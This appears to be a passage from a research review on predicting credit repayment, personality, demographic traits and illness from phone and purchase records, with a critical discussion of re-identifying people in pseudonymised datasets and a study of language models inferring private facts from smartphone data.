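| Study | Credit | Bureau score alone | Traces alone | Traces, for people with no score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Björkegren and Grissen | Phone bills, South America | 0.51–0.57 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Berg and colleagues | Furniture on invoice, Germany | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* | App loans, India | 0.59 | 0.60, or 0.66 with call logs | 0.58 |

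In all three cases the traces predicted repayment at least as well as the bureau did, and they carried different information. In Germany the score from the ten facts correlated only weakly with the bureau's score, at about 0.1, and using both raised the AUC to 0.74. In India the lender held detailed reports on the income, spending and other borrowing of a random subset of borrowers. For this group, call-log features reached an AUC of 0.74 on people the model had not seen, against 0.59 for the financial reports. If that holds elsewhere, a borrower who shares her call log but keeps her bank statements private has given the lender the better predictor of repayment.

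The table can't rank the methods, because both newer studies fully share the missing-labels problem. The German shop had already used the bureau score and the ten traces together to turn away customers whose predicted default rate exceeded 10%, so both predictors probably look weaker than they are. The Indian lender had refused about 145,000 of roughly 417,000 applications. The researchers trained a model on the accepted borrowers, applied it to the refused applicants, and estimated that 42% of them had a default risk under 10%, below the 12% default rate among the borrowers in the sample. This estimate assumes that refused and accepted applicants with the same data behave alike, which nobody can check because the refused applicants never got the loans. The lender also had applicants' payslips and identity documents, and may have refused some people for reasons not recorded in the dataset.

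In *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring* (2020), Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues built a network from call records and scored credit card applicants partly by their links to people who had already defaulted. Their most profitable model used calling behaviour alone, without banking data. In a follow-up, *Evolution of Credit Risk Using a Personalized Pagerank Algorithm for Multilayer Networks* (2020), they report that the phone network was especially useful for people with no credit history, and they acknowledge the ethical concerns about such data.

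Björkegren and Grissen had the same kind of records. They counted how many contacts a person had and measured how she divided her calls among them, but they ignored who the contacts were because they did not want her chance of a loan to depend on her friends. An applicant can consent to a lender reading her call log, but a friend whose past default lowers her score has not consented, and the applicant may not know about the default.

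A lender may not need such intrusive data. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, cite a study by Shema at a large Rwandan phone company, which found that airtime top-ups alone predicted repayment about as well as much fuller customer records. Some other recent work can't settle such questions because it doesn't use data from real borrowers. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025), for example, tests scoring without a financial history on a synthetic dataset of Istanbul residents, so a model that does well has recovered only the patterns that the dataset's makers put in.

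### When people know the rule

All of these scores rely on people continuing to use their phones as they did before they were scored. Once a loan depends on phone use, people have a reason to change it. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a man had used 30 SIM cards to work out an online lender's rules and then taken $30,000 in a day. Ordinary borrowers respond too. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for bigger digital loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in mobile money accounts.

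*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in Nairobi. The researchers recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones, who agreed to install an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, but not the content of calls or texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid cash rewards, about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, to people whom a rule classified in a particular way. For example, one offer was up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed from a person's phone use that she had a high income.

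In the first weeks the researchers paid people to change one habit at a time, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, to find out how hard each habit is to change. They assume that the cost of moving a habit away from its natural level *x*₀ grows with the square of the distance, at a rate *c*. If a rule pays *β* for each extra unit, the person who gains the most from it chooses

*x* = *x*₀ + *β*/*c*

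so habits with a low *c* shift a lot. Sending texts had a *c* of 0.035 US cents and making calls 0.48. The ordinary rule for guessing high income paid 0.63 cents for each call someone made and deducted 0.40 cents for each text she sent. The formula then predicts that people will make about one extra call a week and send 11 fewer texts, and those missing texts have nothing to do with anyone's income.

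Björkegren and colleagues' remedy is to build the reaction into the training. Instead of choosing the weights that best fit people's natural habits, the computer chooses the weights that will fit best after people have responded to them:

total = sum over people of (*y* − *α* − *β*(*x*₀ + *β*/*c*))²

Here *y* is the right payment for that person and *α* is a constant. The adjusted income rule lowers the deduction for a text to 0.11 cents and adds a small further deduction for evening texts, while the payment for a call hardly changes.

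In the last stage the researchers assigned people at random to an ordinary or an adjusted rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to the paper, give an example of the disclosed version, which told participants in plain language how many shillings they would gain or lose for every ten calls or texts. Participants also got a calculator for trying out different habits. Across all the characteristics tested, the typical error in the payments was:

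| Rule | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, kept secret | $3.78 |
| Ordinary, disclosed | $4.64 |
| Adjusted, disclosed | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the ordinary rule 23% less accurate, and the adjustment cut that loss to 9%. For the income rule alone, the adjusted version's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

These percentages describe rules that predicted poorly to begin with. Phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income among the participants, who were fairly alike and whom the app had observed only briefly. Each rule also used at most three features so that people could read it on a small screen. A lender's score with thousands of features would be harder to explain and probably harder to exploit.

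Among participants who did not know the rule, only 39% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, against 75% among those who did. The uninformed participants wanted the money and tried to look like high earners, but mostly guessed wrong about how high earners use their phones. Similarly, a customer who wants to control what her call log implies about her can stop using her phone, but she has little chance of changing the right habit unless someone tells her the rule. Even among people who know the rule, some have an advantage, since the best tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy to change their habits as the worst tenth did.

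### Whether borrowers gain

The repayment studies measure whether the lender gets its money back. They can't show whether the borrower is better off, because none of them compares people who got a loan with similar people who, by chance, did not. Repayment is weak evidence of benefit. Mwesigwa and colleagues, who spent nine months among credit-scoring firms in Nairobi, note that lenders in Kenya face accusations of charging more than 100% a year, and that some borrowers there pay off one digital loan by taking out another. A model trained on repayment counts the first of those loans as a success.

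Default also harms borrowers. In Kenya, default rates on digital loans have reached 40%, and by 2020 the credit bureaus had negative entries on more than 2.6 million people, about 15% of whom owed less than two dollars. Björkegren and Grissen's study was possible because the South American phone company accepted almost anyone, but nearly 800 of its customers lost their service and got a bad mark at the credit bureau. For many of them, it would have been the first entry in their credit history.

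## Personality, demographic traits and illness predicted from purchases and calls

Shops and phone companies never find out a customer's personality or health the way lenders eventually find out who repays, so researchers who want to predict these traits ask volunteers to share their records and describe themselves. Others look for early signs of illness in the old bank and shop records of people who have already fallen ill.

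### What Amazon orders give away

*Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) is based on 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 Amazon customers in the United States. The customers exported their own order histories, answered a survey, and agreed to the publication of both.

The researchers kept the features crude on purpose. For each of 1,619 product categories, a customer gets a 1 if she ever bought something in it and a 0 if she didn't, so the model doesn't use price, date or quantity. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the boundary that best separates people with a trait from people without it, on 80% of the customers and tested it on the rest. The AUCs were:

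| Trait | All customers | Customers living alone who share their account with nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Male | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Aged 18–34 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Aged 35–54 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Aged 55 or over | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| White | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Black | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Asian | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Regular smoker | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Regular marijuana user | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Regular drinker | 0.63 | 0.68 |
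| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.82 |

Gender scores highest partly because the researchers added "men" or "women" to a category whenever the word appeared in a product's title.

The jump for diabetes comes largely from the wording of the survey, which asked whether the customer, or anyone in her household or sharing her account, had diabetes. A woman whose husband has diabetes would therefore answer yes, even if he buys his supplies elsewhere. Among the 898 people who lived alone and shared their account with nobody, 7% answered yes, compared with 14% of the others, so perhaps half of the yes answers in shared households were about somebody else. For people living alone, the answer and the purchases describe the same person, so the data are less noisy.

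I would still not put much weight on the 0.82. The researchers used the model trained on everybody and scored only the people living alone in the test group, of whom about 12 would have had diabetes. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 0.15 either way. The marijuana question had the same wording, yet its AUC fell. People living alone were also older (16% were 55 or over, against 11% of the whole sample), and the model may have identified some of those with diabetes by their age.

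Berke and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to find out which products predict each trait, and computed an odds ratio for each product category. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. An odds ratio of 7 means that buying from the category multiplies the odds by 7, if all other purchases stay the same. Rolling papers had an odds ratio of 34 for marijuana, ashtrays 18 for smoking, and needle disposal boxes 7 for diabetes. Since 12% of the sample answered yes to the diabetes question, buying a needle disposal box raises the chance of a yes from 12% to about half.

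For age and race, the signal is spread over many products, each with a weaker link to the trait. Pickles and trampolines are associated with white customers, hair extensions with Black customers, and glasses with people over 55. Some of the associations are hard to believe. Shower caps were a stronger sign of diabetes than needle boxes, with animal muzzles just behind, and the strongest sign of a female customer was a phone holster. Some of these are probably chance matches, because there were 1,619 categories and about 3,400 people to learn from.

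Hiding purchases would protect some traits better than others. When Berke and colleagues deleted product categories at random and retrained the model, the AUC for gender was still above 0.8 with only 15% of the categories left. If a customer kept most of her shopping off the record, her gender would therefore still be fairly easy to guess. Predicting diabetes depends on fewer products, and with 15% of the categories the AUC for diabetes was 0.55. But it was still rising when all the categories had been added, and Amazon has product names and records on far more people, so it might predict diabetes more accurately.

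### Personality from bank transactions

Purchases predict personality much less accurately. *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?* (Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, 2019) used data from a British app that shows people all their bank accounts in one place. The app e-mailed its users a survey, with a tablet computer as a prize, and 2,193 of them completed it and agreed to let the researchers link their answers to a year of transactions. The model's inputs were the share of spending that went to each of 279 categories, plus 34 themes, such as fast food or coffee shops, that a program found by grouping merchants that tend to appear together. The study used shares instead of sums to keep the model from simply measuring income.

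The survey covered the "Big Five", the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It also covered two narrower traits with a closer link to money, materialism and self-control. A random forest predicted the answers of people it had not seen, with these correlations:

| Trait | *r* | Share of variation explained |
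|---|---|---|
| Big Five, average | 0.15 | 2% |
| Materialism | 0.33 | 11% |
| Materialism and self-control, average | 0.30 | 9% |

If traits and predictions both follow bell curves, a model with an *r* of 0.33 picks the more materialistic of two random people 61% of the time. At 0.15, it picks the right person 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The survey is partly to blame for these low figures. It had two questions for each of the Big Five, three for materialism and one for self-control, so the answers are a noisy measure of the trait. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, a number that is 1 when the answers contain no random error:

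corrected correlation = *r* / √reliability

The materialism questions had a reliability of 0.62, and correcting for this raises the correlation from 0.33 to 0.33 / √0.62 = 0.42. The corrected average for the Big Five is 0.21, so the model would explain only about 4% of the variation in a broad trait even if the personality test were perfectly reliable.

Age and gender alone predicted the seven traits with an average *r* of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for spending and 0.20 for all three combined. Age and gender predicted agreeableness better than a year of bank records did. Models based on Facebook likes predict personality considerably better than spending does, and Gladstone and colleagues suggest one reason is that most spending goes on food, bills and other people. Materialism is probably easier to predict from spending because its questions are almost questions about shopping, such as whether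 the person would be happier if she could afford to buy more things.

Most of the links are unsurprising. People high in openness spent more on flights, extroverts on eating and drinking out, and people with little self-control on bank charges. One month of transactions gave an average *r* of 0.15, and six months gave 0.19, the same as a full year.

More elaborate features have not changed these results much. Tovanich, Centellegher and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, studied 1,306 bank customers and added measures of timing, such as how regular a person's spending is and whether it comes in bursts. They again found materialism and self-control easiest to infer. Among the Big Five, only extroversion and neuroticism reached what they consider reasonable accuracy. Gladstone and Matz also co-wrote this paper, so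 the agreement is not fully independent.

Weak predictions can still be worth money. The averages above imply an *r* of about 0.27 for self-control. If a company used such a model to select the fifth of its customers with the lowest predicted self-control, about 32% of those selected would actually be in the lowest fifth, compared with 20% of customers chosen at random. Gladstone and colleagues worry that firms could aim gambling advertisements at people selected this way. Tovanich and colleagues propose more welcome uses, such as apps that help people manage spending, but also mention advertising and credit scoring.

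### Deduction from the numbers someone calls

Phone records can reveal things about people without a model, because many numbers belong to organisations that do only one thing and are listed in public directories. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell tested how much this reveals in a 2016 paper, *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*. In Stanford News (2016), Mutchler said he hoped the paper would help people make informed decisions about how far government access to phone records should go.

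Volunteers installed an Android app called MetaPhone, which sent the researchers their call and text logs. In 2014, when the study had 546 participants, Mayer and Mutchler described the method. They looked up the 33,688 numbers that the participants had been in contact with in two public directories, Yelp and Google Places, which gave a name for 18% of them. They then labelled each organisation by its line of business, usually from the name alone. The share of participants with at least one call was:

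| Kind of organisation | Participants |
|---|---|
| Health services | 57% |
| Financial services | 40% |
| Pharmacies | 30% |
| Religious organisations | 8% |
| Mental health and family services | 8% |
| Gun sales and repair | 7% |
| Political officeholders and campaigns | 4% |
| Cancer specialists | 1% |

Akpan (2016), in *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata*, reports that the final paper covered 823 volunteers. The researchers identified 82% of a sample of numbers after extending their search with a $19.95 public records service and 70 minutes of Google searches.

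Combinations of calls were more revealing than single ones. One participant spoke at length with cardiologists and briefly with a medical laboratory, and called the reporting line for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another was in contact with neurology practices and a hotline for a drug that treats only relapsing multiple sclerosis. A third called a shop that specialises in AR semi-automatic rifles, and then the customer service line of a company that makes them. A fourth contacted locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a shop selling cannabis accessories within three weeks. The fifth called her sister early one morning and a Planned Parenthood clinic two days later.

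Mayer and Mutchler confirmed the heart condition and the gun ownership from public sources. Because the matters were so sensitive, they chose not to contact the other three participants, and those deductions remain unconfirmed. The five examples were also hand-picked, so they show that such deductions are possible but not how often they are wrong. A daughter who arranges her father's cancer treatment, for example, makes much the same calls as a patient and could be mistaken for one.

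Religion is the only sensitive trait for which Mayer and Mutchler give a success rate. They guessed that each person belonged to the religion whose organisations that person called most, and the guess matched the Facebook profiles of 11 of the 15 people they could check. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%, and they do not say how often they would have been right by guessing the most common religion every time.

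Deducing an illness from call records requires only a directory, not volunteers, but it works only on people who have made a revealing call. A patient can defeat it by calling the clinic from a borrowed phone. Berke and colleagues' statistical model needed some customers to disclose their diabetes, but it could then score anyone with a purchase history, including people who had never bought a box of needles. A patient can't evade a model like this unless someone tells her the rule it uses, as in the Nairobi experiment.

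### Bank records before a loss of capacity

A bank or retailer that already knows which customers fell ill can study their past records without a survey. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) did this with customers of Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, where people can sign a power of attorney appointing someone to manage their money if they lose the mental capacity to do so. When the appointed person registers it with the bank, the bank asks about the customer's capacity. The study identified 16,742 customers who had lost capacity by then, in many cases most likely through dementia. It compared their records from the ten years before registration with those of 50,226 other customers of similar age, gender, income, neighbourhood and account activity.

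They tested 344 indicators. Over the last five years before registration, the two groups differed as follows in the share of people with at least one transaction of a given kind. The last column is the AUC that each sign would have if a bank used it alone:

| Transaction | Difference from comparison group | AUC of this sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance allowance received | +29.8 points | 0.65 |
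| Hotels | −9.6 | 0.55 |
| Clothing | −9.1 | 0.55 |
| Gardening | −7.9 | 0.54 |
| Mobile phone | −7.6 | 0.54 |
| Gas and electricity | +5.1 | 0.53 |
| Animal charities | +1.1 | 0.51 |

The paper does not report the AUCs, but they can be calculated from the differences. For a yes-or-no sign, the AUC is ½ + *d*/2, where *d* is the difference between the shares of the two groups that show the sign. A gap of almost ten percentage points therefore gives an AUC just under 0.55, which is barely better than guessing for one person. All of these gaps have a *P* value below 0.001, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance, but with 66,968 people even small gaps can reach that level. The only strong sign is attendance allowance, a benefit for people who need help with personal care. On average, the gap in benefits and care payments of this kind opened about eight years before registration.

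The order in which the changes appeared may be more useful. On average, people who went on to lose capacity were already spending more often on charity, insurance and household bills ten years before registration. They cut back on everyday activities about nine years before registration, on travel at eight, on hobbies at seven, and on clothing and other self-care at six. Financial errors, such as losing cards and forgetting PINs, increased only in the last two years. Trendl and colleagues suggest that people may have paid household bills more often because they forgot to turn appliances off, or used the washing machine more because of incontinence.

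A model that combined all 344 indicators could well predict much better than any single indicator, but Trendl and colleagues did not build one and make no predictions about individuals. They also had no data on medical diagnoses, and some people in the comparison group may have been declining without having a power of attorney.

The customers had agreed to research on their anonymised data through the bank's privacy notice when they opened their accounts. Everyone in the first group had lost the capacity to manage money by the time the researchers analysed the data, so few of them could have reconsidered their agreement, however they had understood the notice.

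### Loyalty cards before a cancer diagnosis

Ovarian cancer often begins with bloating and stomach pain, which many women treat with medicine from a shop. Five-year survival is 93% for women diagnosed at the earliest stage and 20% for those diagnosed at the latest. In *Association Between Purchase of Over-the-Counter Medications and Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis*, Brewer, Hirst and colleagues (2023) examined whether loyalty card records could reveal these purchases before a diagnosis. With the women's explicit consent, two British retailers supplied the records of 153 patients and 77 women without ovarian cancer. The comparison group was so small that the researchers used each woman in it about four times on average to get two matches per patient.

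Eight months before diagnosis, painkillers and indigestion remedies made up a larger part of the patients' shopping, with an odds ratio of 2.9. That figure compares purchases, so a few heavy buyers could account for much of it. When the researchers compared each patient with her matches and adjusted for contraceptive use and household size, the two together showed no significant increase. Indigestion remedies alone showed a significant increase at nine months (odds ratio 1.38), as did painkillers alone at 19 months (1.18). But 24 months and three groups of products make 72 comparisons, and about four would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

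The best AUC for indigestion remedies, 0.65, overstates their predictive value because it is the highest of 24 monthly figures and covers only women who bought such remedies. Of the 153 patients, 90 bought none at these shops in two years, so a warning system based on these purchases would have missed them. Some of the others presumably bought the remedies for a husband or child.

One result suggests that the records contain information a questionnaire would miss. The patients and the other women did not differ significantly in how often they reported indigestion, but they did differ in how often they bought remedies for it.

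Even a much stronger association would not be enough for a diagnosis. Brewer and colleagues started with women who had cancer and asked what they had bought. A woman who receives a warning wants to know the chance that someone who buys these things has cancer, which depends on how common the disease is, as in the earlier example of customers wrongly flagged as unemployed. A sign that triples a risk of 1 in 5,000 raises it to 3 in 5,000. To learn whether a warning is worth sending, researchers would have to fix the cut-off in advance, apply it to women whose cancer status is not yet known, and count how many of those flagged turn out to have the disease.

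In a larger study now under way, described in *Cancer loyalty card study-2 (CLOCS-2)*, Toopchiani, Codling and colleagues (2026) plan to recruit 1,450 people with one of ten cancers and 1,450 without, and to examine up to six years of their purchases at Boots and Tesco. Recruitment is due to run until January 2028. They want to define a purchase threshold that could trigger an alert and to measure how well it predicts cancer. If a participant's card belongs to someone else in the household, that person must also join the study before the researchers request the data.

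If purchases can predict illness, a retailer could infer an illness that a customer doesn't know she has. Her consent to the use of her purchase records could not be a decision about whether to reveal the illness, because she wouldn't know about it.

Group differences are enough to answer questions about whole populations. *Shopping Data for Population Health Surveillance* (2025), a review, cites research in which rising sales of remedies predicted seasonal illnesses such as flu up to four weeks ahead. Such a forecast can be accurate even if many buyers are healthy, just as the Rwandan district averages were fairly accurate despite large errors for individuals.

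### Language models reading a phone

All of these methods need data in rows and columns. Large language models can also read calendars and photos, and they already have general knowledge, so nobody has to train them on people who disclosed the trait. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what such models can infer in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. They paid 465 American volunteers $15 each to install an app that read their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos, and on iPhones their reminders. This goes beyond metadata, since photos and calendar entries are content.

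The app picked photos likely to be sensitive, such as screenshots, favourites and anything in a folder named "private". Two openly available models from Meta, Llama 3.3 for text and Llama 3.2 for images, then guessed at matters such as the volunteer's health, politics and relationships. A further step chose the five guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be true. The whole process took under three minutes on average, and the volunteers then rated each guess:

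| Rating | Share of guesses |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Some of the accurate guesses were very specific. The models correctly inferred that one person had a history of ADHD and was taking Concerta for it. About 8.5% of all guesses were about medical conditions and 4.5% were about religion.

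Radway and colleagues compare their 48.8% with an earlier finding that data brokers identified people's gender and age group correctly 24.4% of the time. The comparison is unfair to the brokers, who had to guess the same traits for everyone, while the models could choose what to guess. Some guesses were also easy, such as that a volunteer owned a home in the suburbs, had a moderate to high income and probably had dependants. However, the models were well behind the best available when the study appeared, and they received only ten photos per person.

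Wrong assumptions about income were the most common mistake, making up a third of the inaccuracies that volunteers described. They typically arose because a model took the neighbourhood's wealth for the person's own. The sample made this error more likely, since 29% of the volunteers earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8% of Americans. In 19% of cases the model had the time wrong, for example by describing something the volunteer no longer did, and in 12% it had the wrong person. It inferred that one volunteer had a personal connection to a horse, perhaps as its owner or a frequent rider, but the person next to the horse in the photos was the volunteer's daughter. A better model might avoid some of these errors, but no model can correctly infer a person's income from her address if she is poorer than her neighbours.

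Almost a quarter of the guesses concerned "the user or someone close to them". One, which the volunteer rated accurate, was that the volunteer or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. The volunteers had agreed to share their data, but the relatives and friends who appeared in it had not.

People felt comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses and 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate guess bothered them, it was usually because the subject was private. Afterwards, 52% said they would change what they let apps see, and willingness to share photos fell the most.

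## Re-identifying people in records without names

Companies that share phone or payment records usually remove the names and describe the data as anonymous. But the data is normally only pseudonymised, meaning that each customer's records are filed under a code. Anyone who works out which code belongs to a particular customer can read everything else filed under it. Privacy researchers call matching a code to a person re-identification. It is easier when people's records differ more from one another, and they differ surprisingly widely.

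### How few purchases single someone out

In January 2015, *Science* published a study of three months of credit card payments by 1.1 million people at 10,000 shops in an unnamed OECD country. Each record gave a customer code, the day, the shop and the price, but no name or account number.

The researchers explain their test with a man called Scott, who went to a bakery on 23 September and to a restaurant on 24 September. Someone who knows this can search the data for customers who visited both places on those days. If there is only one, he must be Scott, and the searcher can see that he also bought shoes and groceries on 23 September, and how much he spent.

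Unicity is the share of people whom a given number of such points singles out, where a point is a place and a time. To measure it, the researchers pick *p* points at random from a person's own records and call this set *I*ₚ. They then look for everyone whose records contain all of those points, a group they call *S*(*I*ₚ). The person always belongs to the group, so if it has only one member, the points have singled that person out:

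*ε*ₚ = (number of people for whom |*S*(*I*ₚ)| = 1) / (number of people tested)

Here |*S*| is the number of people in the group. In the card data, *ε*₄ was 0.90, so four points singled out 90% of customers.

Rough arithmetic makes this less surprising. If each of the 1.1 million people made 30 payments across 10,000 shops and about 90 days, an average of about 37 people would share each of the 900,000 combinations of shop and day. If people chose shops and days at random, the chance that any of the 36 others who shared Scott's first point also shared the second would be about 1 in 800. But shoppers crowd into the same supermarkets on the same days, and neighbours use the same shops, which is presumably why it takes four points instead of two.

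Knowing roughly what someone paid also helps the searcher identify them. The researchers sorted prices into broad ranges, such as $5 to $16 for a payment of $15.13. Adding the price range to each point raised unicity by 22% on average. Unicity was already high at four points, so most of the increase must come from cases where the searcher knows fewer.

Blurring the data gives limited protection. In one test the researchers replaced each shop with a cluster of 350 neighbouring shops, each day with a 15-day window and each price with a broad price range. Four points then singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%.

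Women and people with high incomes were easier to re-identify. Four points singled out 93% of women compared with 89% of men, and 93% of people with high incomes compared with 88% of those with low incomes. These groups differed most in how evenly people divided their visits among shops. The researchers didn't try to establish the cause.

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) had already found a similar result in 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. The records gave locations by the hour and by phone antenna, and four of these points in time and place were enough to single out 95% of the people.

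### Singled out and named

The card study made headlines, and that April *Science* printed two letters with opposite reactions to it. In *A new privacy debate*, Meyer and Gotz (2015) accepted that anonymisation doesn't work. They wanted policy to stop relying on it and instead require safeguards against improper storage, sharing and exploitation of data, because disguising records also distorts the information medical research needs.

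Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing data intrusion threats*, thought the card study had overstated the danger. The card study didn't link any record to a name. Its researchers took their four points from the dataset itself and didn't show that an outsider could reliably collect such points about an ordinary customer.

Barth-Jones and colleagues also object that a person who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the population. The data probably covered only a fraction of the country's card users. Suppose two people in the country went to Scott's bakery and restaurant on those days, and only one of them banks with the company whose data the searcher holds. The search returns a single match, but there is an even chance that it isn't Scott. Barth-Jones and colleagues add that the data left out cash and other banks' cards, so a searcher who saw Scott at the bakery can't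 be sure that the visit is in the records.

De Montjoye and Pentland, two of the card study's four researchers, wrote a reply that was printed with the letter. Their example of a realistic searcher is a retailer that receives a bank's nameless records for analysis and already holds names, dates and purchases from its own loyalty scheme. They also list receipts, public check-ins at restaurants and the location data that smartphone apps collect. They argue that cash payments only mean the searcher needs a few more points. A searcher may well know which bank Scott uses, and so know that he is in the data, in which case lookalikes at other banks don't matter.

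The reply ends by dismissing estimated probabilities of re-identification as "not a useful basis for policy", which is odd because the card study had called for a more quantitative assessment of how likely re-identification is. Barth-Jones and colleagues make the stronger case about terminology, because unicity measures how distinctive records are, and whether anyone puts a name to them also depends on what else people know. But their letter does not estimate how often a searcher would succeed.

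### Hiding people in groups

A year later, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2016), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, argued that the card study had blurred its data badly and then blamed blurring in general. Statisticians have long used a stricter standard, *k*-anonymity. It concerns quasi-identifiers, facts such as age or postcode that don't identify anyone alone but may do so in combination. In a *k*-anonymous dataset, every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least *k* − 1 others, so a searcher who uses them has at most a 1 in *k* chance of picking the right record. In an invented example with *k* = 3, the data holder changes three hospital records like this:

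| Original age, sex and postcode | Published version | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 58, male, 1204 | 58–69, either sex, 1201–1207 | Kidney cancer |
| 63, male, 1201 | 58–69, either sex, 1201–1207 | Stomach cancer |
| 69, female, 1207 | 58–69, either sex, 1201–1207 | Lung cancer |

A neighbour who knows that a 63-year-old man from postcode 1201 was in this hospital can't tell which of the three rows is his.

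The card study, by contrast, used ranges fixed in advance and blurred each column separately. A fixed range may contain only one person's purchase, and blurring columns separately doesn't guarantee that each combination of values belongs to more than one person. A *k*-anonymity program first groups similar records, then blurs each group only as much as needed to make its records match on the blurred columns.

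Sánchez and colleagues asked for the card data to test this, but the card researchers couldn't share them for contractual and privacy reasons. They instead used records of nearly four million hospital discharges in California in 2009. The state had already masked some details, so they filled the gaps with plausible values to approximate the riskier original. In that version, someone who knew a patient's census details, hospital, length of stay and quarter of admission could have singled out almost 75% of the records. Applying *k*-anonymity reduced that figure to zero. Grouping values into fixed ranges still left 51 records unique, even with only two ranges per column, which destroys a great deal of information.

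de Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall”*, replied that the hospital data bear "no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data sets", on which such methods fail. The hospital table had nine columns that an outsider might know. The card data had in effect 900,000, with a yes or no for every shop on every day, and to make even two customers identical in all of them the data holder would have to blur nearly everything.

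The hospital data also had no code linking one patient's separate admissions, and Sánchez and colleagues call releasing such a code with sensitive data "very rash". That is sound advice, but following it would rule out the linked records this dispute is about, and with them the predictions of wealth, repayment and personality that depend on such records. Sánchez and colleagues mention a variant for linked records, in which every combination of up to *m* purchases must appear at least *k* times, but they didn't test it. Their experiment therefore settles the question only for tables with a few columns, not for phone and payment records.

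### Incomplete and very large datasets

A statistician can calculate an answer to the objection that a matching record in a sample might belong to someone outside it. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, imagine an insurer that publishes nameless records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds exactly one record that matches the sex, date of birth and postcode of an employee, John Doe, and the breast cancer he has told people about. The record also contains details of a failed treatment. The insurer protests that the record could belong to one of the 99,000 customers it left out.

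How good this defence is depends on how rare the combination of facts is. Let *q* be the chance that a random person has it and *n* the size of the population. The expected number of other people who share it is then

*λ* = (*n* − 1)*q*

The chance that nobody else shares it is about *e*^−*λ*. If *j* others do, the match is right with a chance of 1/(1 + *j*), and averaging over all possible values of *j* gives

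chance that the match is right ≈ (1 − *e*^−*λ*) / *λ*

*q* is hard to estimate for a combination that appears only once in the sample. Rocher and colleagues estimate it with a model that learns from the sample how common each fact is and which facts tend to go together.

They applied the model to the best-known re-identification. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from his postcode, date of birth and sex. For Weld, *λ* is about 0.54, which gives a 58% chance that he was the only man with those details and a 77% chance that the match was correct. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

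Weld's case partly supports the critics, since a match on three facts that looked conclusive had nearly a one in four chance of being wrong. But that chance falls quickly as more facts are matched. By the model's estimate, 15 demographic facts would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. When Rocher and colleagues trained the model on 1% samples of American census data, about 5% of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique turned out not to be. They also list real cases of re-identification. In 2016, for example, journalists identified politicians in the anonymized browsing histories of three million Germans and uncovered their medical information and sexual preferences.

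All of this concerns demographic facts, whereas the dispute over phone records was about whether someone who is unique among a million people is still unique in a whole country. El Emam, who had co-signed the 2015 letter, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) checked his method against three months of call records for a million people. The method assumes that everyone is either unique or matches exactly one other person. Starting from 200,000 of these people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but they actually singled out 69%.

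Unicity fell slowly as the dataset grew. With three points it was 98% among 100,000 people and 93% among a million, and with four points it was still 98% among a million. Farzanehfar and colleagues then simulated records for larger populations, based on what time of day people call, how much they call and how they divide their time among places. They estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million.

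A simulation can be wrong, so they also calculated a lower bound. Unicity falls more slowly with each additional million people, so a straight line extended from the last measured stretch runs below the true curve. At 60 million people, this line gives a minimum unicity of 22% for four points and 87% for five.

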